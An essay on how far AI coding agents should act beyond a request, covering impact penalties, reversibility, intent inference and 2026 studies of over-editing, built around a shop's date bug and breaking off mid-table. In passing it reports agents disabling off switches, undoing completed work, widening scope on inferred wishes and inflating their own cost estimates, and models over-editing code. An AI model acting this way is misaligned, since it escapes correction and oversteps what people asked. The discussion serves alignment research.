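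Measuring *R* is difficult because every action changes the world in countless trivial ways. Armstrong and Levinstein compare a forecast of the world with the AI switched on to a forecast of the world with it left off. In one version, they describe each world using billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the most that switching on the AI changes the probability of any combination of these facts. The individual facts needn't be important, since an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them.

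Using probabilities also excludes accidents that nobody could foresee. If the AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits and the voter's mood then decides a tied election, the effect is large but unpredictable, so the AI's impact still counts as low.

An AI that minimises its impact may do nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest exempting the effect that people want. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and without it people would choose at random. The impact penalty could compare only those worlds in which the chosen stock turns out to be the best. Good advice then adds nothing to the penalty, but any other influence on the world still adds to it.

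In the shop's case, the agent would need an exemption for the corrected dates, and somebody would have to decide whether it covers only the returns page or all six pages. A low-impact rule can restrain an agent once the scope of the request is clear, but it can't determine that scope.

### Counting what remains possible

Later researchers replaced the billions of facts with estimates of what an agent could still do after acting. They worked in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, and tested this in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which the agent moves one square at a time.

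Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making situations harder to reach. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β × *d*, where β is the weight of the penalty and *d* is the relative reachability measure:

```text
d = (1/N) · Σ max( reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0 )
```

A state is a complete description of the board. The current state is *s*, the baseline state for comparison is *b*, and the sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. The value of reach(*s*, *x*) is 1 if the board is already in state *x*, lower if getting there takes more steps, and 0 if the agent can never get there. Taking the maximum with 0 discards negative differences, so the measure counts only states that are harder to reach from *s* than from *b*.

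A simpler rule would penalize the agent whenever it can't return to the baseline state, but the penalty would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In one test, the agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal, and any push made the original position impossible to restore. Under the simpler rule, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck, while under relative reachability it took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

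Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the worry that designers may give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. The agent should therefore keep its ability to pursue other goals, including ones nobody has thought of. Their method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the task reward with this:

```text
r(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)
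```

*r*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Each *i* is an auxiliary goal, which the agent isn't pursuing. *Q_i*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action *a* now and then pursued the goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. The first sum adds up how much the action changes these totals, the second puts it on a common scale, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

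The vertical bars make the penalty count gains as much as losses. This matters because an agent that disables its own off switch loses nothing and becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In Turner and colleagues' test, the agent using the full method left the switch alone, while agents penalised only for losses disabled it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a more practical reason to care about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. Their agent receives a bonus on top of its task reward:

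```text
bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s)
```

*F*(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next. *V_i*(*s*) is γⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps task *i* would take from state *s* and γ is between 0 and 1, so quicker tasks have higher values. If chance affects *n*, *V_i*(*s*) is the average of γⁿ. *D*(*s*) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, and β is again a weight.

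A second version replaces *n* with the larger of two numbers: the steps the task would take from the current state and the steps it would take from a baseline state. The agent then gains nothing by making a future task easier than it would have been anyway. In a deterministic environment, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the present with the starting state has a reason to take the dish away. Agents in the 2018 experiments did so. If a colleague deleted the shop's warranty page while a coding agent was working, the same incentive would lead the agent to restore it.

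The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. It removes the reason to interfere with other people but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A coding agent with this incentive might correct the returns page, wait for the employee to close the ticket, and then restore the old code.

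Attainable utility preservation uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for each effect only once, so it gains nothing by undoing its work. Unfortunately, it also gains nothing by cleaning up harmful side effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind will knock over a vase unless somebody closes the door. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. Similarly, a coding agent might pause the shop's nightly backup to work on the database and never restart it.

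In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the beginning, and preventing harmful reversals through the task reward, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that such an agent has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it keeps receiving reward after the task is done. They want an agent to reverse steps that only served the task, such as opening the door, but keep the results of the task, such as the intact vase. They conclude that no existing baseline achieves both.

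### A small diff with a larger impact

These researchers tested their measures on simulated boards, so this shop example is only an illustration with invented values. Suppose the agent corrects the returns page by subtracting eight hours from every delivery time. This fix is even shorter than converting to the customer's time zone, and it gives the right date for the parcel in Los Angeles, but it is three hours off for customers in New York. The alternative is to carefully redesign the shared function while leaving the invoices as the accountants need them.

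The first three rows of the table show how easy three later tasks would be in each case. A value of 1 means no work remains, and 0 means the task has become impossible. The other rows give the results of the formulas when doing nothing is the baseline, the tasks are equally likely, and β and *D* are both 1.

| | Do nothing | Subtract eight hours | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the returns page for New York | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
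| Add a seventh page with local dates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Let customers choose their time zone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Attainable utility penalty, before weighting | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Future-tasks bonus without a baseline | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Future-tasks bonus with a baseline | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The hard-coded fix makes two of the later tasks harder, because somebody must first find and remove the eight hours. Its relative reachability penalty is (0.2 + 0 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.10. The redesign makes every task easier and receives no penalty, although its diff is many times longer. A low-impact rule can therefore favour the larger edit, unlike the edit-size penalties some researchers use in training.

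Attainable utility preservation reverses the ranking because it penalises the gains. If either fix earns a task reward of 1 and λ is 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the hard-coded fix scores about 0.89 and the redesign about 0.66. The agent therefore chooses the fix that leaves more work for later. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that penalising gains can hinder an agent from making desirable changes. The reason for penalising them also applies poorly here, because an agent that disables its off switch gains power for itself, whereas a better date function helps anyone who works on the shop. It would make more sense to penalise gains in the agent's own access and permissions but not improvements to the code.

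Without a baseline, the future-tasks bonus has the opposite fault. It is higher after a redesign than after doing nothing, so the agent would have a reason to redesign the function even if nobody had complained. Adding a baseline removes this incentive.

The results also depend on which tasks are on the list. All three concern the dates that customers see. Suppose we add a fourth task, printing invoices with the date the tax office expects, and a careless redesign lowers its value from 1 to 0.4. The redesign's relative reachability penalty rises to 0.15, and the hard-coded fix's penalty falls to 0.075. An agent that didn't know about the invoices would still give the redesign the lower penalty.

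### What version control can restore

Nobody could calculate these measures exactly for a real shop. The exact future-tasks method ran out of memory on a board with three boxes and three coins. An approximation still left about one side effect per attempt, compared with three without the bonus. For language-model agents, researchers have turned to the simpler question of whether somebody can undo a particular action. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), they have asked it mostly when evaluating agents and less often when training them.

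Version control software such as Git keeps earlier copies of a program's files. As long as a redesign of all six pages stays on a separate branch, the team can discard it with one command, so it is reasonable for the agent to try the redesign there even if it isn't sure that anyone wants it. The experiment doesn't put the shop at risk, though it may waste the reviewer's time.

Git restores only what people have put into it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the full earlier state, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Three kinds of change in the shop could fail this test:

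- **Migrated data.** The command that overwrote the delivery times fails the first requirement unless the shop has a backup. The agent could avoid the problem by writing local times to a new column and leaving the UTC times where they are.
- **Published interfaces.** If the courier's software calls the date function over the internet, the courier may adapt its software to the new version. Restoring the old function would then break the courier's software a second time.
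- **Messages.** If the agent emails corrected dates to customers, it can send another correction, but customers will still have read the first email.

A less obvious problem is that undoing an agent's change can erase work that other people did afterward. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, another writer changed it, and the researchers then restored the copy from before the agent's edit, which erased the other writer's work. Merging the versions preserved changes in separate paragraphs, and the procedure did not go ahead when the changes overlapped. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added since, although the database then looked just as it had at the start. In Git, undoing a commit in the documented way did not restore a merge that had been in progress. These were small tests of specific recovery methods,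 so they show how recovery can fail but not how often it does.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible for the rest of a task. An agent should therefore leave such actions until last. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for, and those that are irreversible. Sending an email belongs to the third group, since the sender can follow it with a correction.

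Zhai and colleagues tested what happens when a user changes the instructions partway through simulated tasks, such as planning an event. Their agent found the earliest action that conflicted with the new instructions and resumed from just before it. This worked about as well as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. An agent working on the shop would get most of this benefit by finishing the redesign on a branch and showing it to the employee before changing stored data or anything the courier uses.

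Other systems score recoverability. *POLAR* (2026) gives a tool call the most credit if another call can reverse it exactly, less if another call can only compensate for it, and none if its effects are irreversible or reach outside the system. If an undo option has a deadline, it counts only until then.

Judging whether an agent's actions could be undone did not reduce interruptions in Waghmare and Sufi's test on 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks. Their rule, which requires approval for actions that are hard to undo or might leak data, would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have triggered 1,895. People may also disagree about what is recoverable. When Sufi reviewed draft ratings of 148 tools with help from an AI, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were stricter. The disagreements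 were partly about whether outsiders might notice a change and who could reverse it.

### Objections to penalising impact

Doing nothing isn't always a safe standard of comparison. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if the system driving it stops acting. Similarly, if an agent has converted half of the shop's orders to a new format, stopping there may be worse than finishing or going back.

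Undoing old work can also be harmful. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that by the time an agent reverses a change, other people may have made decisions that rely on it. They distinguish this from tidying up soon after a task, which is usually welcome.

An agent can only count the effects it knows about. If it doesn't know the courier's software exists, it will estimate zero impact on the courier, however carefully it applies the formula. Naiff and Goel also describe how an agent could get around a limit on its own power by creating a second agent that the limit doesn't cover. Coding agents already delegate work to other agents, so a useful measure of impact would have to include what those agents do.

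Small effects can also add up. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a series of AIs could together have a large impact even if each had a small one. Six agents that each correct one page of the shop would be a modest example.

The weight of the penalty is also hard to choose, because too high a weight stops the agent from acting and too low a weight permits the damage. Designers might start high and reduce the weight until the agent does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the next reduction could take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

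Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a partial answer by adjusting the penalty's weight automatically. The weight rises after a harmful decision and falls slightly after a harmless one, which keeps the rate of harm near a limit the user chooses. The penalty adds up how far several reviewers' scores for an action differ from their scores for a cautious alternative. It resembles attainable utility preservation but doesn't estimate future options.

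The researchers tested the method on text-based games and on 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough patch, a medium one and a minimal one. The minimal patch served as the cautious alternative. The researchers had a deliberate flaw added to about half of the thorough patches, and a weaker model reviewed all the patches. The agents were allowed few steps, so they solved fewer issues than such models usually do.

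| Choice of patch | Issues with a flawed patch chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, with a 5% limit | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed within its limit, but it solved about half as many issues as always choosing the thorough patch. The experiment is weak evidence about scope because the minimal patch was the one that took the agent the fewest steps, not necessarily the narrowest, and the researchers didn't measure whether any patch made later work easier. The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each decision did harm, but harm from a badly chosen patch to the returns page might not appear for a year. The penalty counts differences in either direction, so it rises even when reviewers prefer a patch to the minimal one.

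A small effect isn't necessarily better than a large one. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Naiff and Goel suggest restricting only actions whose impact is high and whose value is low or very uncertain. This would stop an agent from renaming every date field in the shop to suit its taste, but allow a redesign that the employee clearly wants.

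This requires the agent to know what people value, and impact measures were meant to reduce the need for that knowledge. Lindner and colleagues propose a more modest use for these measures, in which a high penalty prompts the agent to ask its designer for feedback. In the shop, the agent could correct the returns page without asking, but would check with the employee before overwriting the delivery times or changing what the courier receives.

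## The case for inferring what the person wants and asking when unsure

The employee who complained about the returns page could want at least two different jobs done. The employee may want that page corrected today and nothing else changed, or may have noticed one wrong page and assumed that whoever fixed it would fix the date everywhere. The agent can measure its diff, judge the structure of the code and work out which steps it could undo, and still not know which job the employee had in mind. On the fourth view, the agent should look for evidence of this in the request, the conversation and the code, act if the evidence is good enough, and ask if it isn't.

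### Learning a goal from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches a person's behaviour and infers what reward they are pursuing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using this to make robots helpful. First, the robot would adopt the person's reward as its own, so a robot that watches people get coffee in the morning would want coffee for itself instead of wanting to get it for them. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare supplies are or what to do when the pot has been left on the hot plate.

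"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, on what each of them does and on θ, a description of what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these as it watches the human act. Because the reward is shared, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it. The robot will ask what the button with the steam symbol does when the answer is likely to help it serve the human better, without being separately programmed to ask.

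One of their examples shows why a small hint can be valuable. The human makes two office items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human barely prefers paperclips, and the robot initially treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A human who ignored the effect on the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is somewhere above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

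The employee could give the same kind of hint by adding "I've only looked at the returns page" to the complaint, which would make it much more likely that a fix to the other pages would be welcome.

Games like this are hard to solve exactly. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) made the calculation exponentially easier and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. A language model doesn't solve such a game when it reads a bug report, but it can sensibly start from the same theory. Its goal is whatever the employee wants, and the sentence about the returns page is possibly incomplete evidence of that goal.

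### The repository as evidence

What people have already done to the code is also evidence of what they want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have usually been living or working in a place before a robot arrives, so the state of the place partly reflects what they care about. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room. She would probably have broken it by now if she didn't mind breaking it, so the robot goes around it.

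Their algorithm considers different things Alice might want, simulates how she would have behaved in each case, and looks for the wishes that best explain the room as the robot finds it. It then combines them with the task:

```text
final reward = reward inferred from the present state + λ · reward for the stated task
```

The weight λ sets how much the stated task counts.

Unlike an impact penalty, this method can recognise side effects that people want. In one test, a toy train needed a new battery from time to time, and nobody could replace a used one. Relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach, penalised using up the battery. Shah and colleagues' robot noticed that one of the two original batteries was gone and the train was still running, so it inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It delivered the second battery even when its stated task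 was only to go to the door.

A code repository, which holds a program's files and their history, offers similar clues. Suppose colleagues have rewritten the shop's invoice page three times since the first sale abroad. Each time they adapted the currency, language or address format to the customer but left the date in UTC. They had the date in front of them and could easily have changed it, so the agent has some reason to think they kept it on purpose. The warranty page also shows a UTC date, but nobody has opened that file in years, so its date is much weaker evidence of intent.

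Shah and colleagues' method failed in a case like the warranty page. They put a vase on the robot's route but far from any route Alice would have taken. When the robot knew where Alice had started, it concluded that the intact vase was no evidence of her wishes, and broke it. When it was unsure where she had started, it considered that she might have passed the vase, and avoided breaking it. An agent should be similarly careful with code that nobody has had a reason to touch. The courier's dependence on UTC times might be such a case, since no colleague has ever tried to change them and so none has had to object.

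What an agent can infer also depends on how long things took to reach their current state. The longer a vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that somebody is protecting it. But when the robot overestimated how long Alice had been at work, it got worse at inferring her goal, because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that she doesn't care much about apples. Similarly, if colleagues had switched two of the shop's pages to local dates last week, the agent could reasonably suspect a project in progress, whereas taking five years to switch two pages would suggest that nobody is in a hurry.

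This evidence can mislead, because an unnoticed bug looks much like a deliberate decision. All six pages have shown UTC dates from the beginning, and an agent that took this as a preference would preserve the bug it was asked to fix. The complaint shows that UTC is unwanted on the returns page, but not whether it is wanted on the other five. Shah and colleagues met a more general form of this problem, because the preferences they inferred usually favoured leaving things alone while the task required a change. They added the reward for the inferred preferences to the reward for the task, but they suggest that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what she wants.

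The tests used small simulated boards whose rules the robot already knew. The method also relies on people having shaped what the robot sees. If an agent wrote the invoice page last month and nobody read it closely, its date is poor evidence of what the accountants want.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and expect the models to infer intent within limits. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic published in January 2026, calls for requests to be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Somebody who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, so giving only one would be too literal. Rewriting an essay's argument would be too liberal if somebody asked only for better flow, since they probably don't want the content changed.

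Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should mention any other bugs it finds during a repair, since users usually want the whole program to work, but that it needn't fix them. If the user wants a repair done in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should still try to do it that way. They want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and they warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. They also list asking more questions than a simple task needs among the habits that make the model annoying.

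In the shop example, how this advice applies depends on how the agent counts bugs. If the other five pages have five separate bugs, the agent should point them out. If all six pages share one bug in one function, the agent was arguably asked to fix that bug, and fixing only the returns page might be too literal. The text leaves this to Claude's judgement.

OpenAI relies more on an agreed boundary. In September 2025 it added a principle that compares an agent to a consultant working under a scope of work, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Under the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), the agreement covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval. The agreement can be built into a product, as when a user switches on automatic edits in a coding tool and asks it to fix a memory leak. It can also come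 from a short exchange. In OpenAI's example, a model asked to book a business trip first reads back the dates, the hotel area and a spending limit of $4,000.

Once the scope is settled, OpenAI never allows the agent to exceed it, even when the agent believes that doing so would help the user. An agent that thinks a wider scope would give a much better result should say so and seek approval. Within the scope, it should keep side effects small and prefer easily reversible steps. When the user's intent is unclear, it can make a safe guess and state its assumptions, but it should take more care where a misunderstanding could do irreversible harm. An agent under these rules would correct the returns page, report the other five and wait for permission to change the shared function, unless the employee or the product had already given it.

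OpenAI has revised the document several times since then, and reorganised it on 29 October 2026. It now wants models to show good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while staying faithful to what people intend (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's idea of what somebody wants (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The company also revised its guidance on side effects, according to a release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an older one and judged them "philosophically and practically similar", so the approach to scope is probably the same even where the wording has changed.

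These are statements of intent. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

### What a question is worth

Neither document gives a number for how unsure an agent should be before it asks. A small calculation, using invented figures for the hours people lose, can show what that number depends on.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the employee wants only a local fix and a 30% chance that they want the redesign. If the agent patches when the employee wanted the redesign, people lose three hours on a second request, a second review and the removal of the patch. If the agent redesigns when the employee wanted a patch, people lose ten hours reviewing changes to six pages and backing them out. Asking takes half an hour of the employee's time and, we assume for now, always gets a correct answer.

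Patching without asking then loses 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 hours on average. Redesigning without asking loses 0.7 × 10, or 7 hours on average. Asking first loses 0.5 hours either way.

The agent can do better by reading the repository first, for signs such as the invoice page's history. Say this costs 0.1 hours and leads the agent to the right conclusion 90% of the time, whichever job the employee wants. The reading favours a local fix in 66% of cases (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). The agent is then about 95% sure and patches. In the other 34% it is only about 79% sure that the employee wants a redesign, so it asks. The average loss has three parts:

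```text
reading                               0.10
patching when that is wrong    0.03 × 3   = 0.09
asking in the unclear cases    0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17
total                                 0.36
```

The agent needs to be more certain before redesigning than before patching because a mistaken redesign wastes more time. It should patch without asking if the chance that the employee wants a redesign is below one in six, since one-sixth of three hours equals the time lost by asking. By the same reasoning, it should redesign without asking only if the chance that the employee wants a patch is below one in 20.

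The best first step also changes with the stakes. The next table varies only the loss from a patch that was too small.

| Hours lost if the patch was too small | Patch at once | Ask at once | Read, then patch or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.15** | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.36** |
| 12 | 3.60 | **0.50** | 0.63 |

If the returns page is an internal screen that two people use, the agent might as well patch it and see whether anybody complains. If the courier's programmers will start building on the shop's dates tomorrow, the agent should ask straight away. With these figures, patching at once is best when a patch that is too small loses less than one hour, and asking at once is best when it loses more than about 7.7 hours. An agent has to read some code to reproduce the bug anyway, so the choice is often how much more to read.

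When a step is irreversible, asking is worthwhile at a much lower chance of error. If wrongly overwriting the stored delivery times would waste 200 hours, even a 1% chance of being wrong wastes two hours on average, four times as long as asking would take.

### People who don't know what they want

The calculation assumed that the employee knows the right answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the same, since the human in their game knows θ from the start. But the employee in the shop has probably never heard of the shared function, and the accountants are responsible for the rule about invoices. The game also has only one human, while a shop has several people who may want different things.

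Even a few wrong answers make asking much less useful. If one answer in ten is wrong and the agent obeys it, asking immediately loses 1.29 hours on average, which is worse than patching without asking. Most of the extra loss comes from employees who approve a redesign they didn't need. At the same error rate, reading first and then patching or asking loses about 0.51 hours, because the agent asks less often and already has evidence when it does. This assumes the employee's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's.

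The agent can also get a better answer by asking about something the employee can see. An employee who doesn't program may guess if asked, "Should the date function require a time zone?" The agent could instead ask, "The invoice also shows 4 March for this parcel. Is that date right, and who would know?" The answer may lead the agent to the accountants.

Sometimes the best way for an agent to find out what a person wants is to show them a draft. GitHub recommends asking for the smallest possible patch first, as a probe, with a list of every file it touches and anything risky about it. The agent in the shop could patch the returns page, build the redesign on a separate branch, and show the employee all six pages before and after. The employee then doesn't have to imagine what the redesign would do, and may notice the invoice date without knowing that any rule exists.

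In the calculation, wrong answers add another 0.44 hours on average when the agent has read the code and still needs to ask. Such a draft would therefore justify up to about 27 more minutes of the employee's time if it prevented all of them.

One weakness of drafts is that people are tempted to keep code that looks finished. GitHub distinguishes changes that are easy to write from changes that are easy to own, and counts anything that touches billing, privacy or compliance as hard to own, however simple the code. The accountants still have to make the decisions about the new invoice page, though a draft can show them what they are deciding.

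### The cost of attention

The time spent answering questions also adds up across agents. If an employee runs ten agents a day and each asks one question that takes half an hour to answer, the employee spends five hours answering them. If the agents read first and ask only in the 34% of cases that are unclear, the employee spends about 1.7 hours, which is still a lot.

People who receive too many requests may stop reading them. OpenAI warns that asking for confirmation of trivial steps could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". If the user automatically says yes to "Shall I redesign the date function?", the average loss is about seven hours, the same as if the agent had never asked. The team would also have a record that the user approved the redesign, even though the user never considered it.

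Waiting for an answer can take more time than giving one. Suppose the agent works overnight and a question delays the repair by eight hours. Reading first and asking when unsure would then lose about 3.1 hours on average, while patching at once would lose 0.9, so the agent would do better to patch and leave its question for the morning. The agent can often both act and ask, although the calculation treats them as alternatives. It can correct the returns page in a way that suits either answer, for instance through the optional time-zone setting, and ask about the other five pages afterwards.

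### Inference as an excuse

An agent allowed to act on what people probably want can justify almost anything. It might reason that the employee dislikes wrong dates, that the shared function causes them, and that the employee would therefore be glad if it rewrote both the function and the database behind it. Each step sounds plausible, but the employee hasn't agreed to any of them.

Shah and colleagues saw an early form of this in their results. In one test, the robot had no task, noticed that Alice had put two apples in a basket, and began harvesting apples. They count this as a success because Alice wanted apples harvested, but they doubt that such behavior is always desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given. In the shop, the equivalent would be an agent that sees colleagues converting prices to local currencies, concludes that the shop is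 going international, and starts translating the pages.

One possible safeguard is to let the agent use inference to narrow its work but never to widen it. The agent could then leave invoices alone because of the invoice page's history, but it would have to ask before acting on a hunch that the employee would like five more pages fixed. This is close to OpenAI's rule about agreed scope, and it would have prevented the rewrite of the database. Applied strictly, though, it causes under-scoping. If someone complains that customers keep seeing wrong delivery dates and doesn't name any pages, the agent has to infer which pages the complaint covers. It therefore needs to distinguish working out what the request means from adding goals of its own. This is sometimes hard, and researchers have begun to test whether agents can do it.

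An agent can also get around the limits through a calculation like the one above, because it supplies the figures itself. If it puts the chance that the employee wants only a patch at 30% instead of 70%, and the time lost to an unwanted redesign at one hour instead of ten, redesigning at once appears to lose only 0.3 hours on average and looks better than asking. The agent can easily underestimate the time lost, since it writes the code in minutes and a colleague spends the afternoon reading it. A team can stop the agent from relying on some of these estimates, for example with a standing instruction that any change to invoice dates needs the accountants' approval, however sure the agent is that they would agree.

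## How much agents change beyond what the task needs

How many standing instructions a team needs depends on what agents do without them. Four studies from 2026 measured how much agents change beyond the task, and their results seem to conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that leading models rewrote large parts of functions that needed only a one-word correction. Luo and colleagues found that repair systems changed more than twice as many lines as developers did when fixing the same bugs. But Goel and colleagues report that agents' code is about as necessary as developers' code, and *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents restructured code less often than developers did. The studies used different tasks and models, but much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what they counted.

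### Short functions with a known fix

Identifying the excess in an edit requires knowing what edit would have been enough. Zhu and colleagues therefore took 400 short Python problems from a public benchmark, each with a correct solution and tests, and put one or two small errors into each solution, such as swapping `<` for `<=` or shifting a list index by one. They kept only the broken versions that failed the tests. The minimal repair is to reverse the errors, which changes a single token (a word, number or symbol of code) in half the tasks and never touches more than two lines.

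Each model received the problem statement and the broken function and replied with a corrected version. For the replies that passed the tests, the researchers calculated the excess edit:

```text
excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)
```

*C* is the corrupted function, *G* the known fix and *M* the model's repair. The distance *d* is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one is wrong. The known fix is at a distance of 0.01 from the corrupted function. A repair that corrects the wrong token and replaces 19 others is at a distance of 0.20, so its excess is 0.19. The average excess over 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting was 0.195. The formula compares only the sizes of the two edits, so a repair that passes by changing a different single token has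 no excess.

The one-line bug that GPT-5.4 answered with 60 new lines came from this benchmark. The researchers gave the same function to 20 models. Among those whose five attempts all passed, the median number of lines a model inserted ranged from 2 to 60.

Five leading models produced 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 labeled each repair by what its excess consisted of, and a repair could have several labels.

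| Type of over-editing | Share of the 530 repairs |
|---|---|
| Broad input checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Solving the task again in a different way | 63.2% |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| New features, such as extra plots | 23.6% |
| Backup resources or hard-coded data | 3.2% |

Unneeded changes to a program's output are probably the most dangerous type. In one task, a function recorded processor use and wrote one record per line to a file. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but also made the function write a single combined list, which could break any program that reads the file line by line.

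These shares describe the worst repairs, the 530 that made up about 6% of the five models' passing repairs. About a third of the models' passing repairs changed no more than the known fix did. Large edits can also be legitimate. An annotator who didn't know which model had written each repair examined 100 high-excess repairs and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and four were unclear.

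The request's wording may have encouraged additions. It ended with "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably take "complete" as an invitation to add missing checks.

### Counting lines in real repositories

Luo and colleagues studied repairs to whole projects, which, unlike a ten-line function, have callers, documentation and test suites that a model can also edit. They collected the successful patches of 28 systems, many built on models from 2024 and 2025, from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of November 2025. For each task, they divided the number of lines the system changed by the number the developer changed, then averaged these ratios for each system. On average, all 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed about 122% more and also added more branching to the code.

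The increase ranged from 18% for a system called Agentless to over 15,000% for one built on the model GLM 4.6. The second figure is so high mostly because of the counting method. Of that system's 341 successful patches, 320 included tests or scripts for reproducing the bug. The benchmark stores developers' tests separately from their fixes, so an agent that writes a test appears to change more than a developer who also wrote one.

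Averaging ratios can also exaggerate the difference. Suppose a system changes as many lines as the developer on nine tasks, and on the tenth it changes 20 lines where the developer changed one. Its average ratio is 2.9, or 190% more than the developer, although its typical patch is no larger than the developer's.

Tests don't explain all of the difference in these older systems. Two of the most successful, Trae and Lingxi, edited no tests or scripts in their successful patches and still changed 98% and 82% more lines.

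Goel and colleagues studied newer models and separated code from everything else. They ran 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in GitHub's command-line coding agent and kept the patches that solved their tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the ratio for the median model depended on which lines they counted:

| Lines counted | Agent's lines for each line the developer changed |
|---|---|
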